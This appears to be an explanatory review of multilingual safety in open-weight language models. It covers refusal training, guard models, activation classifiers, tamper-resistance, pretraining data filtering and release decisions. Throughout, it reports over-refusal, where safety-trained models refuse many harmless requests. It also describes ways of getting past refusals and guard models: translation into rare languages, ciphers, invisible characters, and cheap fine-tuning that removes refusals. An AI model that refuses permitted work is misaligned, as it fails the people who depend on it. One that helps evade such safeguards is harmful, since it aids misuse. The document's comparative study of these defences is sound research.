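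The benefit therefore carries over well on average, but not to every language. After training, Apertus-8B still complied with 9.7% of harmful requests in Zulu, down from 12.4%, and with 6.9% in Hausa. In a few untrained languages, some of the gain may come from the model refusing more requests in general. After training, Llama refused 14.8% of the harmless twins of harmful requests in Irish, up from none, and 10.7% in Basque, up from 0.8%.

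Including a language in the training doesn't guarantee an improvement either. Olmo's compliance with harmful requests in Amharic, one of the trained languages, rose from 5.8% to 23.1%, and it refused none of the harmless Amharic requests. Perhaps the training taught Olmo enough Amharic to answer requests it had previously misunderstood, without teaching it to refuse the harmful ones.

### Is training in English enough?

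Krasnodębska and colleagues tested this with two Llama models, of 8 and 70 billion parameters, whose refusals other people had removed. They trained both models with DPO on different parts of RefusEU. The table gives the share of harmful requests that got an unsafe answer, averaged over all 12 languages and, separately, over Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

| Model version | 8B, all 12 | 8B, those six | 70B, all 12 | 70B, those six |
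|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's original | 10.3% | 18.5% | 3.0% | 4.4% |
| Refusals removed | 59.4% | 59.0% | 67.9% | 68.7% |
| Then trained in English only | 2.5% | 3.3% | 5.1% | 9.1% |
| Then trained in the 11 other languages | 2.1% | 2.9% | 2.0% | 2.9% |
| Then trained in all 12 languages | 3.5% | 6.0% | 0.5% | 0.8% |

They conclude that English training alone is not enough, but their results support this only for the larger model. After English training, that model still gave unsafe answers to 19.8% of harmful requests in Slovenian, compared with 1.5% after training in all 12 languages. The smaller model did slightly better with English alone. The 12-language set also had 12 times as many examples, so part of its advantage in the larger model may come from the amount of data.

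English training also reduced the share of the smaller model's answers that were in the same language as the question, by nearly 40% in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. An English refusal still withholds help from someone planning harm, but it may be useless to a Slovak speaker who asks about suicide.

Training a model to refuse in one language also made it refuse more in others. After training only in English, the smaller model gave unsafe answers to 6.2% of requests in Latvian, down from 53.9%. Training only in Latvian helped less in English, where the rate fell from 74.7% to 35.0%. The effect was stronger between related languages. For example, training in Czech lowered the Polish rate to 3.9%. However, the models had been able to refuse until someone removed that behaviour, so the training may have revived old refusals, which could be easier than teaching new ones.

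All 12 languages are European, and Polish has far more web text than Swahili or Yoruba. Stronger evidence of transfer comes from *How I Aligned Your Model*, which includes a public Llama-3.1-8B model trained on RefusEU. The model gave almost no unsafe answers to MultiJail requests in nine languages, eight of which are not in RefusEU.

That result could also mean that the model refuses too much. The preferred answer in every RefusEU example is a refusal, so nothing in the dataset teaches a model when to help. Scores on a multilingual knowledge exam fell by less than a point in each language, but exam questions rarely resemble harmful requests, so the exam would not reveal over-refusal.

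### Why harmless examples matter

A study of Singlish illustrates what can happen when the training data has no harmless examples. Singlish is an English creole from Singapore that borrows from Malay, Tamil and several varieties of Chinese. In *Safe at the Margins*, Lim, Khoo and colleagues (2025) used real posts from Singaporean forums to train SEA-Lion, an 8-billion-parameter model for Southeast Asian languages that had no explicit safety training.

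One study compared direct preference optimisation (DPO) with Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which can learn from single answers labelled good or bad. The study's harmless prompts had only one answer each, so only KTO could use them.

| Training | Toxic answers to harmful prompts | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5% | 9.3% | 0.2% |
| Imitation | 9.8% | 98.5% | 1.2% |
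| Imitation, then KTO with both kinds of prompt | 8.7% | 99.6% | 1.0% |
| Imitation, then KTO with harmful prompts only | 8.4% | 99.3% | 30.6% |
| Imitation, then DPO with harmful prompts only | 8.1% | 99.4% | 24.0% |
| DPO alone, with harmful prompts only | 7.4% | 92.7% | 69.4% |

The last version gave the fewest toxic answers of these, but it refused more than two thirds of the harmless prompts. KTO also caused many false refusals when trained only on harmful prompts, so the missing harmless examples seem to matter more than the choice between the two methods. MSafeTemp's training got around the same limitation by using an unnecessary refusal as the worse answer to each harmless request.

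The paper's abstract reports a 99% reduction in toxicity, but toxic answers fell from 50.5% to 8.7%, a reduction of 83%. The 99% figure is close to the final refusal rate, since the best version refused 99.6% of harmful prompts. Most of that version's remaining toxic answers must therefore also have counted as refusals, perhaps because they repeated offensive words from the prompt.

General ability fell by about 3% on average across a set of standard tests. The training also reduced toxic answers to standard English prompts about minority groups from 19.5% to 5.9%. Lim and colleagues hope the approach will work for other English creoles, but they tested only Singlish, which shares much of its vocabulary with English, the best-resourced language. The test prompts also came from the same collection as the training prompts, so the 1.0% rate of false refusals may not hold for other kinds of harmless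 request.

### Editing a small part of the model

A cheaper repair changes only safety neurons, the parameters most closely tied to refusals. Liang, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, found that these neurons overlapped less between low-resource languages and English than between common languages. Their method calculates a single change to the weights that makes harmful requests in other languages produce activity more like that of harmful requests in English. In words, it minimises:

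cost = remaining difference from English on harmful requests + disturbance to harmless requests + size of the change

Each part has a weight that sets its importance. A formula gives the answer directly, so the model needs no further rounds of training.

Liang and colleagues tested the edit on 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, which they translated by machine. A guard model counted the unsafe answers.

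| Model | Japanese: before → after | Bengali: before → after | Hebrew: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 149 → 81 | 179 → 144 | 109 → 115 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 79 → 34 | 110 → 65 | 39 → 46 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39 → 9 | 98 → 60 | 48 → 24 |

The edit helped in most cases but left many failures in Bengali, and both Llama models got slightly worse in Hebrew. It worked better with MPO, an existing method of multilingual safety training. The combination reduced Qwen2.5-7B's unsafe answers to 11 in both Bengali and Hebrew, compared with 25 in Bengali and 17 in Hebrew for MPO alone.

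Qwen2.5-7B's scores in mathematics and general knowledge fell by less than half a point after the edit. But the results can depend heavily on the choice of reference examples. When Liang and colleagues used only one of their two sets of examples, Llama-3.2-1B solved almost no mathematics problems and gave unsafe answers 69% of the time, compared with 28% before any edit.

The tests were "zero-shot" only in the sense that the edit had not used the test requests. It had used other examples translated into the target languages, so the results don't show whether it would help in a language missing from those examples. The limit on disturbing harmless requests should discourage over-refusal, but exam scores aren't enough to confirm that it does.

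### Steering with 32 examples of each kind

Aziz and colleagues propose a method that does not change the model's weights. When a small classifier flags a request as harmful, the method strengthens the harmfulness signal, which is often too weak in low-resource languages. For all other requests it removes the signal, which should also prevent some unnecessary refusals.

The classifier learns from ten high-resource languages. Aziz and colleagues then adjust it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from the target language. The table gives the average harm gap, in percentage points, in six low-resource languages.

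| Model | Unmodified | High-resource examples only | With local examples added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 |
| Average | 34.0 | 44.4 | 54.5 |

With the same data, two earlier steering methods did much worse: CAST averaged 33.6 points and AdaSteer 6.8. CAST did no better than the unmodified models, and AdaSteer did worse than them because it refused 52.8% of harmless requests. The new method's gain of about 20 points over the unmodified models is the fairest measure of its benefit.

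Little of that gain came from indiscriminate refusal. Refusals of harmful requests rose from 43.9% to 67.2% on average, and refusals of harmless ones from 9.8% to 12.7%. However, the harmless requests were everyday tasks, and ones that closely resembled the harmful requests would be a harder test. Results varied by language. With the method, Qwen refused 87.2% of harmful requests in Yoruba but also 48.6% of harmless ones, up from 39.8%.

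Whether the method carries over to a new language depends on the model. Qwen and Gemma improved without any examples in that language, while Llama got worse. A classifier adjusted for one low-resource language worked about as well in the others for Gemma, but much less well for Llama.

The method barely changed scores on a multilingual exam in four of the languages. This is only weak evidence that it preserves ability, because many of the scores were already close to chance.

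### Several routes to refusal

The other repairs try to make existing refusals work in more languages. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, try to make refusals harder to switch off. They call current models "fail-open" because suppressing one internal signal can be enough to stop them refusing. A fail-closed model would have several independent signals, any of which could still cause a refusal if the others failed.

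The training finds the signal that a model relies on to refuse, blocks it temporarily, and teaches the model to refuse without it. Each later round finds the new signal and blocks it along with all the earlier ones, for up to ten rounds. In Llama 3 8B, suppressing all ten signals found this way raised harmful compliance only from 0% to 1%. When the training blocked just one signal at a time, suppressing all ten raised it to 97%.

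Average attack success fell from about 28% to 1.6% across five models and six kinds of jailbreak. The best competing defence reached 2.1%, though the difference could be due to chance. General accuracy fell by about half a point.

The trained models answered 88.5% of harmless prompts, averaged across two sets. They answered 97% of everyday requests, almost as many as before. On harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, the average fell from 92% to 80%, and for Gemma 2 9B from 100% to 76%. That second set has only 50 prompts, so the exact figures are uncertain, but attack success evidently fell partly because the models became too quick to refuse requests that sound dangerous.

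One of the six jailbreaks alters the text by reordering its words. The defence cut its average success rate from 39% to 5%, although it still worked on Gemma 2 9B 21.5% of the time. There is much less to improve with full encodings, because small models already give almost no harmful help in response to Base64. Results from small models would also be weak evidence of how well the defence works on larger models that can decode such prompts.

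The main tests also use English requests, so they don't show whether fail-closed training helps in other languages. Extra routes to refusal would help if translation weakened only some of them, but they may all fail together if a model barely detects the harm in a Yoruba request.

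## Which protections remain once the weights are public?

Once a model's weights are public, anyone who runs a copy can leave out the guard model and remove the trained refusals with cheap fine-tuning. Excluding dangerous knowledge from the pretraining text gives longer-lasting protection and should work in every language, though a user with the right documents can still give the model the missing knowledge.

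| Protection | Ordinary user | User who rewords, translates or encodes | User who can change the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the weights: trained refusals | Usually hold in common languages | Depend on the model, language and encoding | Fail after cheap retraining |
| Around the model: guard models and activation classifiers | Hold if the operator runs them | Weaker in some languages and ciphers | The user can leave them out |
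| Never learned: knowledge filtered from pretraining text | Holds for harms that need specialist knowledge | Should hold in any language, unless the user supplies documents | Retraining can restore the knowledge |

### What coverage figures leave unproved

A guard model, which screens requests or answers, could make up for weak refusals in rare languages, but only if it works well in those languages. Suppose a model complies with 2% of harmful requests in English and 20% in another language, and its guard misses 5% of those cases in English and 50% in the other language. If the two kinds of failure are independent, 0.1% of harmful requests succeed in English and 10% in the other language. The guard lowers the success rate in both languages, but the rate in the other language rises from 10 times the English rate to 100 times.

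Developers usually describe a guard's coverage by the number of languages it supports. Among the open guards, PolyGuard supports 17 and Qwen3Guard supports 119. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, note that much of such guards' multilingual training data is machine-translated from English. They tested PolyGuard and two sizes of Qwen3Guard in eleven languages, using hateful statements without slurs or swearing and harmless statements that resemble hate speech, such as replies that quote an insult to condemn it. The table gives some results for PolyGuard and the larger Qwen3Guard.

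| Language | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hate missed | Qwen3Guard-8B: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard-8B: hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 60.7% | 0.7% | 26.2% | 8.6% |
| Spanish | 63.5% | 4.3% | 30.5% | 9.3% |
| Polish | 63.9% | 2.9% | 31.1% | 18.6% |
| Arabic | 69.0% | 15.9% | 28.7% | 63.4% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 56.7% | 40.0% | 19.9% | 77.1% |

PolyGuard was trained on Arabic and Hindi, yet it could barely separate hateful from harmless statements in either language. Its AUC was 0.59 in Arabic and 0.54 in Hindi, close to the 0.5 expected by chance, compared with 0.87 in English. Native speakers labelled 86% of the same statements correctly in Arabic and 92% in Hindi, with hateful and harmless statements weighted equally.

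A larger guard model helped little in Arabic and not at all in Hindi. Between the smallest Qwen3Guard and the 8-billion-parameter version, AUC rose from 0.55 to 0.59 in Arabic and stayed at 0.54 in Hindi, while the average for the other nine languages rose from 0.65 to 0.81. Qwen3Guard-8B also flagged fewer harmless statements in Hindi than in any other language, so reporting only false alarms would make Hindi look like its best language.

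These guards were built to judge requests to an AI model, not hate speech, so the results don't show how many harmful requests they would miss in Arabic. The Latin letters may also partly explain the Hindi result, since a guard's list of supported languages doesn't show which scripts it can handle. The test included neither Yoruba nor Hausa, languages in which some open-weight models have weak refusals. Two of the three researchers work for Tuteliq, a company that builds moderation systems. Still, the results are a good reason to ask for a guard's error rates in each language, on both harmful and harmless text, instead of the number of languages it supports.

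### Guards that can't read, and guards that read but don't act

A guard may pass an encoded harmful request because it can't decode the text, or because it decodes the text but still labels it safe. More safety training might correct a wrong label, but it won't help a guard that can't decode the text. *Unread or Unenforced?* tries to tell these failures apart in two open guards, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard. It puts 100 harmful English requests and 100 harmless ones on matching subjects into 19 altered forms.

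For each guard model, one study trained a simple classifier to recognise harm from the guard's activations on ordinary text, then applied it without retraining to the activations on altered text. If the classifier still separated harmful from harmless requests, the guard had presumably represented some of their content. The study compared the classifier's output with the guard's own verdict on the same request.

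At first, Llama Guard seemed able to read 17 of the 19 forms and WildGuard 12. Most of these results were false. Harmful and harmless requests differed in length even after encoding, so the classifier could tell them apart by length. It could also recognise particular requests from its training. With controls for these and similar problems, the counts fell to three for Llama Guard and four for WildGuard.

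The most dramatic early result did not hold up either. Llama Guard had seemed to detect harm in 77% of harmful requests written in one letter-shift cipher while blocking none of them, but the model it was built from can't decode that cipher at all.

The only good evidence left that a guard can read harmful text without blocking it came from text with invisible characters between the letters. About 8 of 100 harmful requests got past Llama Guard this way and 7 got past WildGuard, though both guards blocked most requests written in this form. Even for the requests that got through, the test doesn't show that the guards could have used what they read to choose a label.

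Neither guard blocked more than 2 of 100 harmful requests in any true cipher. A large part of the reason is probably that the guards couldn't decode the text, since one guard's base model couldn't decode 12 of the 19 forms and the other's couldn't decode 14. The researchers nevertheless call these cases "unmeasured", because their method can't rule out that a guard decoded some of the text.

The guards could also treat the same text very differently. When the requests used fullwidth letters, a wide form of the Latin alphabet meant for use alongside East Asian text, Llama Guard blocked 85 of the 100 harmful ones and WildGuard blocked none. WildGuard also blocked 45 of the 100 harmless requests in ordinary text.

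An earlier system called DecipherGuard showed that decoding a request before the guard sees it can repair much of this weakness, but the operator has to anticipate the encoding. *Unread or Unenforced?* also describes work by Fairoze and colleagues (2026), who proved that no filter running much faster than the model it protects can catch every harmful prompt without also blocking harmless ones. They then wrote prompts that the main model could decode but the filter couldn't, and got past four commercial systems and fourteen open guards.

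### Classifiers that use the model's own activations

One way to avoid this mismatch is to monitor the main model's activations. If the model decodes a request, signs of the content should appear in its activations, so a classifier doesn't need to decode the request itself. The classifier in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* worked this way and recognised harm in ciphers once the model could read them.

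The classifier has about 262,000 parameters, while a conventional classifier made by fine-tuning a language model adds roughly 90 million. On a score that gives most weight to keeping false alarms rare, it nearly matched the conventional classifier on biology conversations (82.2% against 82.4%), beat it on chemistry (76.3% against 66.4%), and did worse on a broader mix of high-stakes conversations (66.5% against 74.0%).

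Long technical discussions still caused false alarms, because legitimate experts use many of the same terms as people planning harm. The experiments also didn't include attackers who adapt their text to this classifier. Rare languages may be another problem. Aziz and colleagues found lower harmfulness scores in those languages, which could make a classifier with a single threshold miss many harmful requests.

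### Why only a host can impose these tools

The provider's software controls what reaches a hosted model and what comes back, so a user can get past a guard or an activation classifier only with a request that it misclassifies. Both are separate from the main model, so someone running a private copy can leave them out. A business that offers an open-weight model to its own customers also controls the software around the model, and can apply the same checks.

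The same difference limits defences against fine-tuning. A provider that sells fine-tuning as a service can inspect the customer's data, alter the training or repair the model afterwards. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) point out in *TamperBench* that a developer can do none of this to a downloaded copy. The developer can try to make refusals hard to remove only before release.

### Training meant to resist tampering

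Some methods try to prepare a model for attack before its release, for example by simulating harmful fine-tuning and training the model to keep refusing despite it. The results have been poor. Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models, five of them with published defences, against nine kinds of tampering. For each pairing of model and attack, they searched for the most effective attack settings, counting only attacks that lowered the model's score on a general exam by at most a tenth. Without that limit, an attack could score well by producing a model that complies with every request but is too damaged to give useful answers.

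For every model, at least one attack pushed the StrongREJECT score, which runs from 0 to 1, above 0.74. TAR, which simulates attacks during training, did best among the five defended models, lowering the worst score by 0.12. But it also cut the model's exam score from about 45% to 18% before any attack. More of that drop came from wrong answers than from answers in the wrong format.

Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences themselves to each of three models. No defence reliably withstood all the attacks while preserving the model's abilities. In preliminary tests, models with 32 and 70 billion parameters were about as easy to tamper with as the smaller ones.

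Some defences did better against a much weaker attack, which used a short training run with only 2% harmful examples. A defence called Booster, with its settings tuned for this attack, reduced the post-attack harm score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. Such defences may therefore help a company that fine-tunes a model on imperfect data, but they offer little protection against someone who is trying to remove the refusals.

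### Leaving knowledge out of pretraining

A developer can try to keep a model from learning dangerous knowledge, instead of teaching it to withhold that knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this with biology that could be relevant to biological weapons. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text with that biology filtered out.

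The filter first searched each document for terms on a list of specialist vocabulary. The stricter version removed any document containing at least two of the terms, which excluded 8.4% of the pretraining documents. A milder version passed some flagged documents to a classifier, which could approve them. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

The filtered models scored about as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge. On questions about the removed subject, they did no better than chance when they couldn't compare possible answers. They also substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant text, over ten times as much fine-tuning as models protected by the best methods applied after pretraining could resist. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia articles didn't bring the knowledge back.

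In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens from training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. Filtering had a greater effect on larger models. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was only as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With whole documents removed, the figure was about one thirtieth. Filtered models also learned to refuse medical questions better than unfiltered ones did, despite knowing little medicine.

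Filtering is much less useful against harms that need no specialist knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that removing toxic text doesn't reliably protect a model from attacks that make it produce such text. A model needs no rare facts to write a threat in Swahili, so preventing this would still depend on the model's refusals.

### Does missing knowledge depend on the language of the question?

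Translating a question into Zulu or encoding it in Base64 can get past a model's refusal, but it should not extract a fact that the model never learned and can't infer.

The main test questions in *Deep Ignorance* are in English, and no one seems to have tested the idea directly by filtering a subject from a multilingual model's training text and then asking the model about it in many languages. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists extending data filtering to more languages as an open question. Several experiments with harmless facts provide indirect evidence.

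*Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) uses 2,048 invented facts, such as one about a company that sells silver-plated bicycles. Models not trained on these facts scored at about chance level on multiple-choice questions about them. This supports the assumption that a model can't supply facts missing from its training data, but each of these models was trained on only one language.

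The main danger is an incomplete filter. A list of English terms could miss a Russian article on the same subject, and the model might then answer in Russian. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) continued training an English model on Persian text with particular facts removed. Most of the facts the model had learned in English did not carry over to Persian. A filtered model could therefore fail to answer a question in English but still answer it in another language, so testing it only in English would be unsafe.

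A model's knowledge is not completely separated by language either. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) reports that a model that had learned facts in one language did much better on questions in another when told to answer in the original language. A model that answers a Persian question poorly in Persian may therefore be able to retrieve the fact but not express it in Persian.

Removing knowledge after training, known as unlearning, depends far more on language. Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, taught models facts, mostly about invented authors, removed them using one language and tested 174 combinations of language and script. They compared each result with a model that had never learned the facts:

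access left = (score after removal − score if never learned) ÷ (score before removal − score if never learned)

Each score is the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. If the score is 0.9 before removal, 0.5 after removal, and 0.1 in a model that never learned the fact, half of the access is left.

Removing facts in one language cut access to them by at least 90% in only 18% to 71% of the other languages, depending on the method. In the language where removal worked least well, between 26% and 75% of the access remained on average. Changing the script could be enough to recover a fact. In one example, removal used Hindi questions written in Latin letters. The probability of the correct answer then fell from 0.54 to almost zero when the question was in Latin letters, but only from 0.98 to 0.96 when the same question was in Hindi's usual script. Training the models to forget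 in every language closed more of these gaps but damaged their other knowledge more.

### Supplied documents and retraining

A filtered model can still use information that a user gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues put a relevant passage in the prompt, their filtered models answered biology questions well. Adding circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal activity on chosen subjects, largely prevented this. No combination of defences withstood both fine-tuning and supplied passages. But the passage must contain the answer, so a user who already has the passage may gain little from the model beyond help reading it.

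Retraining is the more serious limit. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models that predict protein sequences (*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*). Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored almost all of the lost performance. The cost rose with model size, but was at most about $80 for the largest model, which had three billion parameters. They estimate that reversing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost under $100 in computing for a user who already had suitable data and knew how to fine-tune a language model.

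*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) made retraining harder by suppressing a subject during pretraining as well as filtering it out. In a test on medicine with a one-billion-parameter model, recovering the lost knowledge took over 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone. Even if that raised the computing cost from $100 to $2,000, many organisations could still afford it.

Finding the data may be the larger obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues note that the biology texts they used for fine-tuning are part of a set of research materials that cost over $200,000 to produce, and genuinely dangerous material could be harder to collect. The protection varies by subject, since a filter adds little if the missing documents are easy to find.

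## What should this evidence change about releasing weights?

Weak refusals in Yoruba or Greek rarely justify withholding a model's weights, but developers should find and fix them before release. Afterwards they can publish a better version, but they can't change the copies people have already downloaded. Whether to release the weights at all should depend mainly on what the model can do once someone has removed its refusals, and tests in rare languages show little about that.

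### Who thinks the gap matters, and why

The argument that language gaps add little risk assumes that refusals can be removed from open-weight models, which most of the field accepts. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test*, an article on terrorist misuse of AI, calls guardrails "probably removable for all open-weight models". If anyone with the weights can remove refusals in every language, teaching the model to refuse in Zulu won't stop them. OpenAI made a similar assumption before releasing gpt-oss in 2025 and tested how dangerous the model could become without its refusals. Neither source is about rare languages, so the conclusion about language gaps is an inference from their claims about refusals in general.

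Yong, Menghini and Bach drew the opposite conclusion from their 2023 experiment on GPT-4. They argued that the shortage of safety training in rare languages used to harm mainly their speakers, but that free translation tools now let anyone exploit it. That includes people who use a hosted copy of an open-weight model and can't change its weights.

Other researchers worry less about attackers than about ordinary speakers of these languages. Deng and colleagues' unintentional case concerns these speakers, as do Dahir's Somali results, in which most answers neither refused nor helped. An expert's ability to retrain the model makes no difference to these users.

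Defenders of openness see public weights as part of the remedy. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) credit open-weight models with enabling research and broadening access, but they also warn that nobody can recall a released model, and they look for a path between fully open and fully closed. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute says the clearest argument for open models is to prevent a concentration of power and treat the technology as a public good, according to the *Media Monitor* (2026) summary of an article in MIT Technology Review.

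The multilingual research gives some concrete support to the argument for releasing weights. Aziz and colleagues needed the weights to measure and strengthen the harmfulness signal in Swahili and Javanese. Lim and colleagues used local forum posts to teach a Southeast Asian model to refuse in Singlish. Outsiders can measure refusal rates on a closed model, but they have to wait for its owner to fix it.

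A repaired model still has to reach users. If a Nigerian team publishes a version of a model that is safer in Hausa, an app that runs the original won't improve until its developer switches. Local researchers also need harmful and harmless examples in their language, and Onuoha and colleagues found that these are often missing. The fact that others can repair open weights is a poor excuse for a developer to skip work it could have done before release.

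These views are mostly compatible because they concern different people: experts who can modify a model, amateurs who can't, ordinary users, and researchers. The dispute is over how much each group should count in a decision about release.

### Are there easier ways to misuse these models?

Recent tests show that many attackers don't need translation. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026), a study from the nonprofit FAR.AI, found that the hosted version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every harmful request made directly. When testers tried to get past its safeguards, it refused almost none, and its answers were nearly as capable as usual.

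The British and American governments' AI testing institutes found that the safeguards on Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did not stop it from attempting to develop software exploits or carry out simulated cyberattacks (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). If a model already helps with such tasks in English, an attacker has no need to translate the request. The assessment gives no results by language.

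Refusals can also be strong for one kind of harm and weak for another. The American institute CAISI found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, likewise helped with exploit development and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did, but seemed more resistant to jailbreaks than other Chinese open-weight models. An average refusal rate for harmful requests in any language would hide these differences.

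Someone who has the weights has still more options. Hossain and colleagues found an effective way to tamper with each of the 21 open-weight models they tested. The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* reports the same result from an international study of 21 models, led by the university and FAR.AI. This appears to be the same study, so the two accounts shouldn't count as separate evidence.

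Getting a model without refusals doesn't always take skill either, because people share the ones they have edited. Someone else had already removed the refusals from the two Llama models that Krasnodębska and colleagues used in their repair experiments. An amateur could download such a copy without knowing how it was made. Running it is harder, since the most capable open-weight models need far more memory than an ordinary computer has, but a small one will run on a good laptop.

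All this considerably weakens, but doesn't refute, the claim that language gaps matter because they are easy to exploit. A person may use a free chatbot built on an open-weight model, get a refusal in English and try an online translator before looking for anything else. Teenagers on a homework app, for example, may not know that modified models exist. The concern about unequal protection also doesn't depend on how easy the attack is.

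### Marginal risk

Researchers often judge the danger of a release by its marginal risk, the harm it would add to what people can already do with search engines, textbooks and existing models. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) developed this idea for open models in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They found that much of the research on misuse hadn't measured marginal risk, because it showed what a model would say without comparing that with what a web search would find.

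Two different comparisons are relevant here:

marginal risk of release = expected harm with the weights public − expected harm with the weights private

marginal risk of a language gap = expected harm with the gap − expected harm after repair

Releasing a model's weights can carry a high marginal risk even if the model refuses perfectly in every language, because someone can remove the refusals. A serious language gap can also add little harm if the model's answers are useless or if everyone who wants to misuse the model does so another way.

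Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people want harmful help from a model. Of these, 900 ask a hosted copy in English, get a refusal and give up. Another 80 translate their requests, and the model complies with 20% of them. The remaining 20 people obtain a copy that does not refuse.

| | Successes through translation | Successes with a modified copy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% compliance in translation | 16 | 20 | 36 |
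| 2% compliance after repair | 1.6 | 20 | 21.6 |

The repair prevents 40% of the successes when 20 people obtain modified copies. If 200 people obtained them, the repair would reduce the total only from 216 to 201.6, or by about 7%. The disagreement over attackers is therefore largely about how many people would try translation and then stop. Experiments on refusals can't provide that number because they count answers, not people.

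The harm from each bypassed refusal depends on what the model can do. The Combating Terrorism Center article describes capability as the limit on how much help a model could give, and guardrails as what determines how much of that help users get. In the article's pilot benchmark on terrorism, almost a third of responses gave meaningful help. A small model that complies in broken Somali may give an attacker nothing they couldn't find in a library. A much stronger model could do serious damage even if it complied far less often, particularly since users can try again.

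The Kimi K3 assessment shows how much the answer depends on the comparison. The institutes gave the model two difficult cyber tasks: developing exploits for 41 known flaws in browser software, and completing a 32-step attack on a simulated company network.

| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Most capable American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit development score | 32% | 24% | – |
| Flaws for which the model achieved the most serious kind of exploit | 0 of 41 | – | 20 of 41 on average |
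| Average step reached in the network attack | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

For anyone who wanted to run a model on their own computers, Kimi K3 was a clear advance over GLM-5.2, the most cyber-capable open-weight model a month earlier, though it looks fairly harmless beside the best closed models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack on a simulated network in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so this doesn't show that the model could break into a well-protected company.

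The closed models' scores also overstate how much help the public can get from them, because UK AISI and CAISI switched off system-level safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Customers get the versions with safeguards on, so a criminal choosing a model would compare Kimi K3 with those.

Public weights also provide privacy. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argues that attackers had been reluctant to use the best AI models because the provider could see their methods and targets. Running a model privately keeps both hidden from the provider. A translated request to a hosted service leaves a record, and the provider can close the account, so translation is less attractive to a serious attacker than its success rate alone suggests.

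Some hosted models are cheap to attack, however. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from FAR.AI, estimates the cost of finding an attack that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. The estimate was under $300 for two of the four closed models tested. FAR.AI found no such attack on the other two and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000. Attackers can already use the two models with weaker safeguards, so releasing another model of similar ability adds less risk.

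This reasoning could justify almost any release if used carelessly, because if each new model adds only a little to the last one, every developer can say that the marginal risk is small while the total keeps growing. The UK's AI Security Institute estimates that GLM-5.2 trailed the most capable closed models in cyber ability by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It would be sensible to compare each release with a fixed set of older tools as well as with the most recent models.

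Companies also have money at stake in how people answer these questions. According to *Media Monitor*, Anthropic argued in a report that the public weights of GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, create a major risk of cyberattacks. Anthropic sells access to closed models. Jensen Huang, who argues for more American open models, runs Nvidia, which sells the chips these models need.

The claim that open models help defenders is just as contested. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. The company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, believes that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, too fast for a hospital to keep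 up.

### What developers test before release

OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), is still a useful example of how to test the danger of public weights. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues trained versions of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, as a well-funded attacker would, rather than relying on its refusals. They then compared these versions with existing open and closed models.

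The modified versions did worse than OpenAI's closed o3 model, which was itself below OpenAI's threshold for "high" risk in either field. Compared with other open-weight models, they might have slightly increased what people could do in biology, but they didn't substantially advance it. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

This test measured marginal risk, and it is much more informative than a refusal rate about the risk from attackers who can retrain a model. But it covered only two subjects. It can't show how the unmodified model responds to a Hausa speaker who asks for help with fraud or suicide, which matters even if the biology results aren't alarming. The gpt-oss model card gives exam scores in 14 languages, including Swahili and Yoruba, but not refusal rates for each language.

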